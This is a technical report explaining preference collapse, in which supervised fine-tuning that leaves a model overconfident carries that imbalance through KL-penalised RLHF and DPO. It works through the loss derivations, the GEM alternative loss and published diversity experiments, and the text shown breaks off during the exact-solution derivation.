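# Preference collapse: how an overconfident supervised model can degrade later preference optimisation

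## The training stages and the claim about them

Preference collapse is a proposed failure of language-model training in which a model gives nearly all its probability to one of two answers even though people disagree about which is better. Jiancong Xiao and colleagues introduced the term in 2024. Developers train a language model in stages, each starting with the model the previous stage produced. Xiao and colleagues traced the failure to the model that preference training starts with, arguing that if this model is already nearly certain of one answer, training on human preferences can leave it that way.

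For example, a user writes "suggest a drink", the only sensible answers are tea and coffee, and 70% of people prefer tea. A model that matched people's preferences would suggest tea 70% of the time and coffee 30% of the time. Researchers call this aim preference matching. A model with preference collapse would suggest tea almost every time.

### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, $\theta$, so that the tokens that actually follow in a very large body of text get high probability. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

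$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{w \sim C}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})\right]$$

Here $w$ is a text from the collection $C$, $w_t$ is its $t$-th token, $T$ is its length, $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. All logarithms are natural. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

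A pretrained model continues a text instead of answering it, according to the post-training guide *What Broke & Why* (2026). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given half a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and plant breeders' rights.

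Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns this text-continuer into something that answers. Developers collect $N$ prompts $x_i$ with example answers $y_i$ and train the model to imitate them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The result is the supervised model, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$. If the data pair "suggest a drink" only with tea, the loss on that prompt reaches zero only when the model gives tea probability 1. Putting probability on coffee does not reduce the loss, even if many people would have liked coffee.

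Developers do not always stop well short of that point. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, whose method much later work followed. The SFT data covered about 13,000 prompts. After one pass through the data, the loss on held-back examples was already rising, the usual sign of overfitting. OpenAI trained for 16 passes anyway, because human ratings of the answers kept improving. Developers may therefore overfit a supervised model deliberately, and the resulting model can be better by at least one measure.

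### Preference pairs and the reward model

In the next stage, people compare answers. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. The comparison data covered 33,000 prompts, and most of the answers came from supervised models. If the supervised model gives tea 99% of the probability, two answers drawn from it will include both drinks only about one time in fifty, so few comparisons will let a labeller choose coffee over tea.

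The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Two people picked at random from the tea-and-coffee population would agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If every pair of answers in the InstructGPT data had divided opinion in the same proportion, 72.6% agreement would mean a split of roughly 84 to 16. Some of the disagreement must come from carelessness and some from real differences in taste, but the agreement rate alone doesn't show how much comes from each.

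To turn comparisons into something a model can learn from, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every answer a hidden score, the reward $r^*$, and makes the chance that people prefer one answer to another depend on the two answers' scores, $r^*_1$ and $r^*_2$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma(r^*_1 - r^*_2) = \frac{e^{r^*_1}}{e^{r^*_1} + e^{r^*_2}}$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The preference probability depends only on the difference between rewards. A 70% preference for tea corresponds to a difference of $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85.

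This assumption is convenient but not always true. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference-training methods, points out that real preferences can be circular, and that pairwise comparisons alone are not enough to identify the types of labeller who produced them. A difference of 0.85 is equally consistent with a population in which 70% of people always want tea and one in which everyone wants tea on seven days out of ten. Only the first population has a minority whose preference a model could erase.

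Developers then train a reward model, $r_\phi$, to estimate the hidden scores. It is often a copy of the supervised model whose last layer they have replaced so that it outputs a single number. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l) \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of comparisons, $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. When 70% of the comparisons favour tea, this loss is lowest if the reward model puts tea 0.85 above coffee. A well-fitted reward model therefore still holds the information that 30% of people want coffee. If the final model has lost it, the loss happened in the step after this one.

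### Reward maximisation and DPO

In that step the developers train the language model to produce answers with high reward, while charging it for moving away from a frozen copy of the model it started from:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

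The frozen copy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the reference model, and normally it is the supervised model. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the charge, which is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

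This whole procedure, with a reward model and then reinforcement learning, is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Ouyang and colleagues added the KL penalty so that the model would not learn to exploit mistakes in the reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) adds that the penalty maintains variety and stops the model from settling on a single high-reward answer. Without it, tea's small advantage in reward would make "always tea" the best policy.

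But how much variety the penalty can maintain depends on how much the reference model has. If the reference model is split evenly between the two drinks, moving to the 70/30 split that people want produces a KL divergence of about 0.08. If the reference model gives tea 99%, moving to the same split produces a divergence of about 0.78, more than nine times as much. The penalty that helps keep a balanced model from collapsing therefore also makes it harder for a lopsided model to recover.

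Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective by a shorter route. Rafailov and colleagues started from the fact that the penalised problem has an exact solution, rearranged that solution to express the reward through the language model's own probabilities, and put the result into the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is a loss on the preference pairs themselves:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m_\theta - m_{\text{ref}})\big)\big]$$

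The average runs over the comparisons in $\mathcal{D}$, and the two margins are

$$m_\theta = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}, \qquad m_{\text{ref}} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

DPO needs no separate reward model and samples no new answers during training, but it still uses the reference model, through the reference margin $m_{\text{ref}}$. This is the reference model's log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, and $m_\theta$ is the same difference for the model in training. If the reference model gives tea 99%, the margin is about +4.6 in a pair where the labeller chose tea and −4.6 where the labeller chose coffee. DPO uses the supervised model both as the starting point for training and as the baseline for measuring progress. When the original supervised model is unavailable, Rafailov and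 colleagues make a substitute by maximising the probability of the chosen answers, which is also SFT.

Preference optimisation, whether by RLHF or DPO, is now often one stage among several. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the post-training of the open OLMo models as SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is correct. Some developers skip preference optimisation. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes going straight from SFT to verifiable rewards, on the grounds that a program can check the answers to every prompt in its reinforcement-learning data. Preference collapse could do harm on prompts whose answers a program cannot check, such as "suggest a drink".

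### The claim and its history

Suppose people are divided between two answers to a prompt, but the supervised model gives one of them nearly all the probability. The claim is that preference optimisation using this model as its reference will produce an aligned model that also gives that answer nearly all the probability, even if the preference data accurately record the division. A less confident supervised model would have led to a more balanced result.

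In the running example, with $\beta = 1$ and an evenly split reference model, the best solution of the penalised problem is exactly 70% tea. With a reference model that gives tea 99%, the best solution gives tea more than 99%. If the supervised model had given coffee 99%, tea would end up with about 2%, although most people prefer it. Penn DBEI, the University of Pennsylvania biostatistics department where Xiao worked, announced the paper's publication in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* and described preference collapse as a process that often favours majority opinions. That fairly describes the harm the paper's authors had in mind, but the mechanism favours whichever answer the supervised model favoured.

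Xiao and colleagues attributed preference collapse to the KL penalty and proposed replacing it with a term that rewards the model for spreading its probability. *Entropic Distribution Matching in Supervised Fine-tuning of LLMs* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which Xiao co-authored, presents GEM, an alternative SFT loss designed to keep a model's answers diverse. Citing the earlier work, Li and colleagues wrote that a collapsed supervised model, meaning one that gives certain outputs near-certain probability, may cause preference collapse in alignment. They concluded that the problem should be dealt with during SFT. In a later version of the paper, this passage appears under "Future work", in a list of possible applications of GEM. In their experiments, Li and colleagues fine-tuned models and sampled from them, but did not continue into preference optimisation. The argument for fixing the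 supervised stage therefore began as an inference from Xiao and colleagues' analysis of the KL penalty, and it needs evidence of its own.

In their survey, Raheja and Pochhi use "preference collapse" in a second sense, to mean that a model trained without a KL penalty puts all its probability on the highest-reward answer, a result they credit to Xiao and colleagues. The outcome for tea and coffee looks the same in both senses, but the causes and remedies differ. In the survey's sense, collapse happens because the penalty is missing, and the reference model doesn't influence the final model. In the original sense, the penalty is present and passes the reference model's certainty on to the final model. The rest of this report uses the original sense.

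A weak penalty lies between these cases and can easily make an experiment's results misleading. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that with a small $\beta$, both RLHF and DPO greatly over-represent the majority. At $\beta = 0.1$ the solution raises the preference ratio to the tenth power, so odds of 7 to 3 for tea become nearly 4,800 to 1, even with an evenly split reference model. A one-sided aligned model therefore doesn't by itself show that the supervised model caused the imbalance.

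### Three effects that resemble it

Diversity loss is a fall in the variety of answers that a model gives to the same prompt. If 70% of people prefer tea and 30% prefer coffee, a model that suggests each drink at those rates, always in the same two sentences, matches preferences perfectly but has very little diversity. A model that recommends only tea, in a hundred different ways, has more diversity but ignores the preference for coffee. Li and colleagues report diversity scores that count distinct word sequences or measure how similar answers are, without using preference data. Diversity loss and preference collapse still overlap. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* argues that a model which fails to represent varied preferences will also struggle to produce varied text, since people often have no strong preference between things like two synonyms. The KL penalty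 is a suspected cause of both problems. Wang and colleagues (2023) blamed it for a drop in diversity, although developers commonly add it to preserve diversity, according to *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025).

DPO can also lower the probability of both answers in a pair. Its loss depends on the gap between the chosen and rejected answers, so the loss can improve while both probabilities fall, as long as the rejected answer's falls faster. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) gives an extreme case in which the DPO loss is zero, but the chosen answer has a probability of only 0.2, the rejected answer has 0, and a third answer that nobody compared has the remaining 0.8. Raheja and Pochhi list this kind of failure as likelihood displacement. In the drinks example, the model would have learned to rank tea above coffee but would mostly suggest something else.

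Models can also degrade when developers train each one on text from its predecessors. Errors accumulate and the language grows more uniform with each generation, even without preference data or a reference model. Li and colleagues discuss this separately from preference collapse and call it mode collapse. The name can be confusing because Rafailov and colleagues use it for a model that settles on a single high-reward answer.

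### What has to be true

The claim is a chain, and it fails if any of its links does.

1. **SFT makes models overconfident.** The supervised model must give some answers far more probability than the range of acceptable answers, or of people's preferences, warrants. Low diversity is only indirect evidence of this, and on a prompt with one correct answer near-certainty is no fault.

2. **The overconfidence passes on.** Preference optimisation must leave the imbalance largely in place at the values of $\beta$, and for the lengths of training, that developers really use. The exact solution of the penalised problem describes where training would end if it ran perfectly, and a real run may stop somewhere else.

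3. **The result is worse than from a less confident start.** This calls for a comparison in which two supervised models differ in confidence and everything after them is the same, including the preference pairs and $\beta$. It also calls for a decision about what "worse" means. The InstructGPT team accepted overfitting because people liked the resulting answers better, so a flatter supervised model might match preferences more closely and still write worse answers.

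Preference matching is also not the right standard for every prompt. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the population believes, which nobody wants a model to assert half the time. On such questions, it is appropriate for a model to strongly favour one answer, so a test of the third link has to use prompts like the one about drinks, where the disagreement is a matter of taste.

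## How supervised fine-tuning makes a model overconfident

The SFT loss is a form of cross-entropy, the standard loss for training a model to predict one item out of many. It includes only the probabilities of the tokens in the examples, but reducing it also changes the probability of every other token.

### The push on a single token

At each position in an answer, the model computes a score $z_k$, or logit, for every token $k$ in its vocabulary and converts the scores to probabilities:

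$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the example has token $i$ at that position, the loss there is $-\log p_i$, which equals $-z_i + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Its gradient with respect to the logits is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_i)}{\partial z_k} = p_k - d_k$$

where $d_k$ is 1 for the example's token and 0 for every other token. Training moves each logit against the gradient. The target token's logit rises in proportion to $1 - p_i$, and every other logit falls in proportion to that token's own probability.

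Li and colleagues give an example with a vocabulary of four tokens, which have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The third token is the target. The push on the four logits is −0.4, −0.3, +0.8 and −0.1. The target gains what the others lose, so the push is equivalent to a flow to the target of 0.4 from the first token, 0.3 from the second and 0.1 from the fourth.

Adding this push to the logits changes the probabilities to about 0.26, 0.22, 0.43 and 0.09. The target is now the most likely token, so always choosing the most likely token would already reproduce the example. The next push on the target is still +0.57, which raises its probability to about 0.63. The push shrinks as the target's probability rises, but it never reaches zero, because that would require a probability of exactly 1, which finite logits can't produce.

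The push also lowers an alternative's score whether or not the alternative is good. If the example is "I like coffee", the word "tea" loses score even though it fits the sentence. It loses more than a nonsense word does, because pretraining gave it a higher probability and the push is proportional to probability.

This calculation makes a major simplification by treating the logits as if each could change independently. A real network computes them from parameters shared across all prompts, so training on one prompt also changes the answers to others.

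### Why the loss alone isn't to blame

Suppose the data pair "suggest a drink" with tea seven times and with coffee three times. The average gradient is still $p_k - d_k$, but $d_k$ is now the share of examples that have token $k$. The push stops when the model gives tea 70% and coffee 30%. More generally,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim d}\left[-\log p(y)\right] = H(d) + D_{\text{KL}}(d \,\|\, p)$$

where $H(d)$ is the entropy of the data, a measure of how spread out they are. Training can't change $H(d)$. It can only shrink the KL divergence, which is zero when the model's distribution equals that of the data. A model that minimised cross-entropy on the true distribution of people's answers would therefore reproduce their disagreement exactly. If a supervised model is overconfident, the cause must lie in the data or in how long the developers trained.

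One possible cause is too few examples per prompt. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that SFT typically uses a single answer per prompt, and proposes training on several. A single answer drawn from the tea-and-coffee population reflects only one of the two preferences. Extra answers help only if they differ in meaning, and the ones in that proposal are rewordings of the same answer. If that answer recommends tea, they would only teach the model other ways to recommend tea.

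Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, calculated how much certainty small samples add. They measure variety by the collision probability, the chance that two answers drawn independently for the same prompt are identical. For tea and coffee it is 0.58, the same as the chance that two random people agree. If a model simply copies the frequencies in $n$ examples, its expected collision probability exceeds the true one by a factor of

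$$1 + \frac{N_2 - 1}{n}$$

where $N_2$ is 1 divided by the true collision probability, or about 1.7 here. One example gives a factor of 1.72, which is complete certainty, and ten examples give 1.07. The excess is larger when there are more good options. With 100 equally likely continuations, 1,000 examples still leave a factor of about 1.1, and over 50 such choices in a row it would compound to about 112. A language model doesn't copy frequencies prompt by prompt, so these numbers illustrate the pressure and don't predict its size.

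Another possible cause is narrow data. Even a model that fits its training examples perfectly reproduces only the disagreement they contain, and developers often choose examples in ways that remove disagreement. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained on two widely used datasets, Alpaca and UltraFeedback. A language model generated Alpaca's roughly 52,000 instructions and answers. They kept only the highest-scoring answer to each prompt in UltraFeedback. If the model that wrote the answers usually recommends tea, a larger dataset of the same kind will only make the supervised model more confident in recommending tea.

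Overtraining can have a similar effect. Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, trained Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, on 12,000 maths problems and tested it on 500 others. The model had to give the answer without any working. Over four passes through the data, its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 4.4% to 7.4%, but its chance of getting at least one correct answer in about 4,000 attempts fell from 82.5% to 63.0%. The model had become more confident in its most likely answers, and only a small portion of its very confident answers were right. Easy problems did the most damage, and by the end of the first pass, further training on the easiest ones was already reducing success over many attempts.

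Maths problems have one correct answer, so overconfidence here means certainty about wrong answers and doesn't involve anyone's preferences. Still, the pattern resembles OpenAI's decision to make 16 passes through the InstructGPT data. A developer who measures only the quality of single answers would see steady improvement and keep training.

### Fine-tuning on a population's answers

Skobelev and colleagues tested whether enough data removes the problem. They define a collision ratio, $R$, as the model's collision probability divided by that of the population it should imitate. A ratio above 1 means that the model repeats itself more than the population does, and a ratio below 1 means that it is too varied. Averaged over many training runs,

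$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 1 + \frac{1}{C(d)}\left[\text{variance} + \|b\|^2 + 2\, d \cdot b\right]$$

where $C(d)$ is the population's collision probability, $d$ is the population's distribution and $b$ is the average model's distribution minus $d$. The variance term can only increase repetition. Each random sample contains too many of some answers, and a model trained on it leans towards them, even if another sample would have produced a different lean. The squared bias, $\|b\|^2$, also adds repetition. Only the last term can be negative, which happens when models underweight the population's favourite answers.

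To measure these terms, Skobelev and colleagues trained 10,000 small transformers on each of two artificial languages whose true probabilities they knew. In one language, the models started from random weights. They were too varied when trained on the smallest samples, but too repetitive for most sample sizes. In the other language, the models started concentrated on 32 common tokens, and after training on 500 examples their collision probability was about 4.5 times the true one. So limited data usually make a model overconfident, but not always.

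The next experiment used real disagreement among survey respondents. The researchers fine-tuned four Gemma and Qwen models, with between 2 and 4 billion parameters, on answers to the General Social Survey, the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. Each prompt described a person's demographic group, asked a survey question and listed the possible answers by letter. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median collision ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, while the median for the fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was already close to 1.

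A little training made Qwen3.5-2B worse, raising its ratio on the General Social Survey to 2.22 before it came down. But beyond roughly 3,000 examples, all twelve combinations of model and survey had median ratios within 10% of 1, and with the full data they were between 0.99 and 1.02. A ratio of 1 could hide a serious error. If 70% of people preferred tea and 30% preferred coffee, a model that reversed those percentages would still have the right collision probability. So the researchers also measured total variation distance, the amount of probability that would have to move to make two distributions equal. Its median, initially between 0.32 and 0.76, fell to between 0.06 and 0.11.

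This result weakens the argument that training on one answer per prompt makes a model overconfident. The General Social Survey data combine 376 questions with about 2,500 demographic groups, so the same prompt would rarely appear twice in a sample of 3,000 examples. The models evidently learned the spread of opinion from different people's answers to similar prompts. Similarly, one example that answers "recommend something to drink" with coffee could stop a model from becoming certain that it should answer "suggest a drink" with tea. One answer per prompt leads to certainty when similar prompts all have the same kind of answer, or when training continues until the model memorises the answer to each prompt.

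The survey experiment was also unusually favourable to SFT. The examples came directly from the population that the model had to match, and each answer was a single letter, whereas ordinary SFT data consist of long answers chosen for quality. The results at 3,000 examples came from models that the researchers had stopped training early. The starting models had already been through instruction training, so their initial repetitiveness can't be attributed to SFT alone.

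In a third experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the same four models on accepted solutions to programming problems and compared the structure of the programs they wrote. Gemma-3-4b's median ratio fell from 1.64 to 0.97 and Qwen3.5-2B's rose from 0.74 to 0.92, so SFT could correct either too little variety or too much. The ratios include only programs that Python could parse. Qwen3.5-4B's share of such programs rose from 13.5% before training to 89.7% after, so the change in its ratio from 0.84 to 1.00 is hard to interpret.

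The gap between the two collision probabilities can't exceed $\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(d \,\|\, p)}$, so a model close enough to the best possible loss can't be badly wrong about variety. For a long answer, however, the divergence adds up over all the tokens. An average excess loss of 0.01 per token gives a divergence of 2 over 200 tokens, and the bound becomes $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. This bound is useless because the gap can never exceed 1.

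### How much variety ordinary SFT removes

Klypa and Cherednichenko trained six models for one pass on Alpaca, the kind of SFT data that developers more commonly use. They then sampled ten answers to each test prompt, cutting them off at 64 tokens. The tests were 100 story endings and 129 short questions. They scored the answers with Self-BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how much the answers to a prompt share words and phrases, so a higher score means less variety.

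| Model | Stories, before SFT | Stories, after SFT | Questions, before SFT | Questions, after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-12B | 11.4 | 22.5 | 12.7 | 44.5 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 12.3 | 24.5 | 13.9 | 45.0 |
| Pythia-12B | 9.3 | 23.8 | 8.4 | 35.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5 | 22.6 | 12.2 | 44.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 24.9 | 22.3 | 31.5 | 44.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 13.8 | 24.8 | 17.6 | 46.6 |

Overlap increased in eleven of the twelve comparisons. The exception was Qwen-3-8B on stories, which Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute to the model's earlier post-training, which left it prone to reasoning step by step even without instructions. When they repeated the experiment with UltraFeedback, overlap increased in all twelve comparisons, though only from 24.9 to 25.6 for Qwen-3-8B on stories.

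Some of the lost variety was probably not worth keeping. A judge model's average quality scores for the stories rose from 2.9–3.9 out of 5 to 3.7–4.8. Incoherent answers have few phrases in common, so a model that stops producing them will look less diverse. One alternative loss in the study reduced Self-BLEU on stories to 5 or less, but its quality scores were 2.1–3.4.

Li and colleagues found a much smaller effect with one of the same models. They compared pretrained Llama-3.1-8B with a version fine-tuned using cross-entropy, sampling 32 answers to each of 100 questions. Self-BLEU diversity, which is 100 minus Self-BLEU, fell from 73.6 to 71.1. Diversity measured with Sentence-BERT, which compares texts by meaning, fell from 14.2 to 13.9 on a scale of 0 to 100.

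The contrast is probably due largely to how the two teams measured variety. Li and colleagues put five worked examples in the pretrained model's prompt to get it to answer questions. They suspect that this narrowed its output slightly, which would make the loss from SFT look smaller than it was. Klypa and Cherednichenko used different prompts, shorter answers and fewer samples. Ordinary SFT seems to reduce variety, but the size of the measured reduction depends heavily on how researchers prompt the pretrained model.

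### GEM

Li and colleagues accept that cross-entropy works when data are plentiful, as in pretraining. They designed GEM (game-theoretic entropy maximization) for the smaller datasets of SFT. Its simplest version changes the flows in the four-token example in two ways. Score moves to the target only from the most likely wrong token, and it stops moving once the target is the most likely token.

The full method turns this into a game between two players. One is the model, with next-token distribution $p$. The other is an auxiliary distribution, $q$, which decides which tokens lose score:

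$$\min_p\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim d,\; y' \sim q}\left[\log p(y') - \log p(y)\right]$$

$$\max_q\; \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim q}\left[\log p(y')\right] + \beta_G\, H(q)$$

Training raises the model's probability of tokens from the data and lowers its probability of tokens from the auxiliary distribution $q$. This distribution favours tokens to which the model assigns high probability, with an entropy term to keep it from concentrating on one token. Li and colleagues call the weight on the entropy term β, but this report writes it as $\beta_G$ to distinguish it from the unrelated β of the KL penalty.

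The second problem has an exact solution. At the maximum, $\log p(y) - \beta_G \log q(y)$ is the same for every token, which gives

$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/\beta_G}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/\beta_G}}$$

So $q$ is a sharpened copy of the model's own distribution, and GEM doesn't need a second network. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the example answer to get $p$ at every position, using the example's own preceding tokens as context.
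2. Raise the probabilities to the power $1/\beta_G$ and rescale them to get $q$, which then counts as a constant.
3. Compute the loss by averaging $\log p(y') - \log p(y)$ over all tokens $y'$, with weights from $q$.
4. Update the model's parameters and repeat with the next batch.

The gradient on each logit is $q_k - d_k$, instead of the $p_k - d_k$ of cross-entropy. At $\beta_G = 1$ the two methods are identical. At $\beta_G = 0$, $q$ puts all the probability on the most likely token, which recovers the simple version. Li and colleagues used $\beta_G = 0.7$ in their experiments. In the four-token example, that changes the push to about −0.46, −0.31, +0.83 and −0.06, so the least likely token is pushed down less than under cross-entropy.

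The difference is greater when the target is already likely. If tea has 99% and coffee 1%, the cross-entropy push on tea is 0.01, and GEM's is about 0.0014. GEM therefore slows the approach to certainty, but doesn't stop it when $\beta_G$ is above zero and there is only a single example. The proof that GEM reaches a spread-out distribution assumes that every token has some probability in the data. In that case, the model's probabilities end up proportional to $d^{\beta_G}$. If the data had the 70/30 split, GEM would give tea about 64%, a flatter split than people's actual preferences.

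Klypa and Cherednichenko proved that GEM has the same gradient as cross-entropy applied to the sharpened distribution $q$. With unlimited training, a GEM model would match a cross-entropy model sampled at a higher temperature, which flattens the output probabilities. They add that SFT stops well short of that point, so the two methods produce different models in practice.

### Why an entropy bonus produces nonsense

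A simpler way to keep a model from becoming too certain would be to subtract an entropy term, $\gamma H(p)$, from the cross-entropy loss, where a larger $\gamma$ rewards spread-out probabilities more. When Li and colleagues tried this, the model's answer about Atlantis contained stray fragments such as "ython" and "_calendar".

They explain that the derivative of entropy with respect to a token's probability grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, so the bonus dominates for very unlikely tokens. Klypa and Cherednichenko object that the derivative with respect to the logit, which training code actually works with, shrinks to zero. That rules out an explosion in the gradient, but it doesn't rescue the method. At the optimum, every token that is missing from the data has the same probability:

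$$p_k = e^{-1/\gamma - H(p)}$$

"Coffee" and a fragment of computer code would be equally likely, because the bonus does not depend on what pretraining taught the model about them. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens. With one target token and $\gamma = 0.1$, the weight that Li and colleagues chose, the optimum puts about 23% of the probability on all the other tokens combined, nearly all of which would be nonsense in any given sentence. Real training stops before the optimum, but the bonus still pushes the model towards it.

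GEM avoids the problem because it never rewards a token just for being unlikely. In the tail of the distribution, $q_k$ is smaller than $p_k$, so the scores of unlikely tokens fall only slightly and these tokens mostly keep their ranking from pretraining.

### What GEM achieved

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback for three passes with each loss. The average entropy of the next-token distribution was 0.42 with cross-entropy and 0.76 with GEM, equivalent to choosing among about 1.5 and 2.1 equally likely tokens. Two common remedies for overfitting barely changed the cross-entropy figure. Weight decay, which keeps parameters small, gave 0.41, and adding noise to the model's input gave 0.43.

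To see whether the extra variety was useful, the researchers sampled 32 answers to each of 805 questions and had a reward model choose the best. Against GPT-4, the chosen answers had a win rate of 47.3% for the model trained with cross-entropy and 50.4% for the model trained with GEM. With only one answer per question, the rates were almost equal, at 24.5% and 24.9%. As expected, GEM's win rate with 32 answers rose steadily as $\beta_G$ fell, from 47.5% at $\beta_G = 1$ to 50.4% at 0.7.

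Results on code followed the same pattern. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the chance of at least one correct program in 100 attempts was 75.5% with cross-entropy and 82.5% with GEM. Single-attempt success was nearly the same, at 32.7% with cross-entropy and 32.6% with GEM. GEM also preserved more of the model's existing knowledge. Average scores on six general benchmarks fell by 0.3 points after SFT with GEM and by 1.5 points with cross-entropy.

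These comparisons used a sampling temperature of 0.6 for both models. If training had reached the optimum, the cross-entropy model would have needed a temperature of about 0.86 to produce the same distribution as the GEM model at 0.6. Raising the cross-entropy model's temperature may therefore provide some of GEM's advantage. The results also don't show that GEM's distribution is closer to people's preferences, since reward models and program tests measure quality. Finding out whether GEM's variety helps later reinforcement learning would require a separate experiment.

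### Confidence in a token, an answer and a meaning

The entropy figures of 0.42 and 0.76 measure uncertainty about the next token. A model can give each token a high probability and still give every complete answer a tiny one. At an entropy of 0.42 per token, a typical 100-token answer has a probability of around $10^{-18}$. The supervised model in the running example, which gives tea 99%, is therefore realistic for one-word answers, or for all the answers that recommend tea taken together, but not for a single long text.

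Chen and colleagues measured confidence in a whole answer using the probability of the text produced by choosing the most likely token at every step. This worked well because their answers were short. For longer texts, researchers often average the log-probability over the tokens. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tracks how SFT changes this average and reports both overconfidence and underconfidence. In many cases, confidence changed for reasons other than answer quality, such as the text's similarity to the training data.

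Variety of meaning is the most relevant kind of variety to preference collapse, and the survey experiment measured it most directly because each letter stood for a different opinion. For open-ended text, Klypa and Cherednichenko used NoveltyBench, where a classifier judges how many of ten answers differ in meaning. After SFT on Alpaca, models trained with cross-entropy scored between 5.8 and 7.7 out of 10, and those trained with GEM scored between 7.2 and 8.7. The pretrained models have no scores, so we can't tell how much variety of meaning SFT removed.

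More uncertainty about tokens doesn't always produce more varied answers. Skobelev and colleagues give the example of a model that stops immediately with probability 0.4 and otherwise chooses one of 100 equally likely endings. Two of its answers match about 16% of the time. Raising the temperature moves the probability of stopping immediately towards 0.5, where two answers match about 25% of the time because both are more often empty.

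*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem in 14 language models. The models put too much probability on a few valid tokens and left the other valid tokens in a long tail mixed with invalid ones. A higher temperature or a looser cutoff therefore produces more of both the valid and the invalid tail tokens. Temperature also can't change which option a model ranks first, so if the supervised model gives coffee 99% and most people prefer tea, no temperature will make tea the more likely suggestion.

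Preference optimisation uses the probabilities of whole answers, which magnify small differences between tokens. Suppose two answers are each 100 tokens long, and the tokens of one are on average 5% more probable than those of the other. The first answer is then about 130 times as probable as the second, which gives a reference margin of about 4.9. This is slightly larger than the margin of 4.6 for the model that gives tea a probability of 99%, even though the supervised model may not be nearly certain of any single token.

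## How the reference model's bias passes into the aligned model

Preference optimisation with a KL penalty has an exact solution, which shows how much of a supervised model's imbalance carries over to the aligned model. The relative probability of any two answers under the aligned model depends only on the reference margin, the difference between their rewards, and the penalty weight β.

### The exact solution

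For a single prompt, the penalised objective for a distribution $\pi$ is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

To find its maximum, multiply each answer's reference probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\, e^{r(y')/\beta}$$

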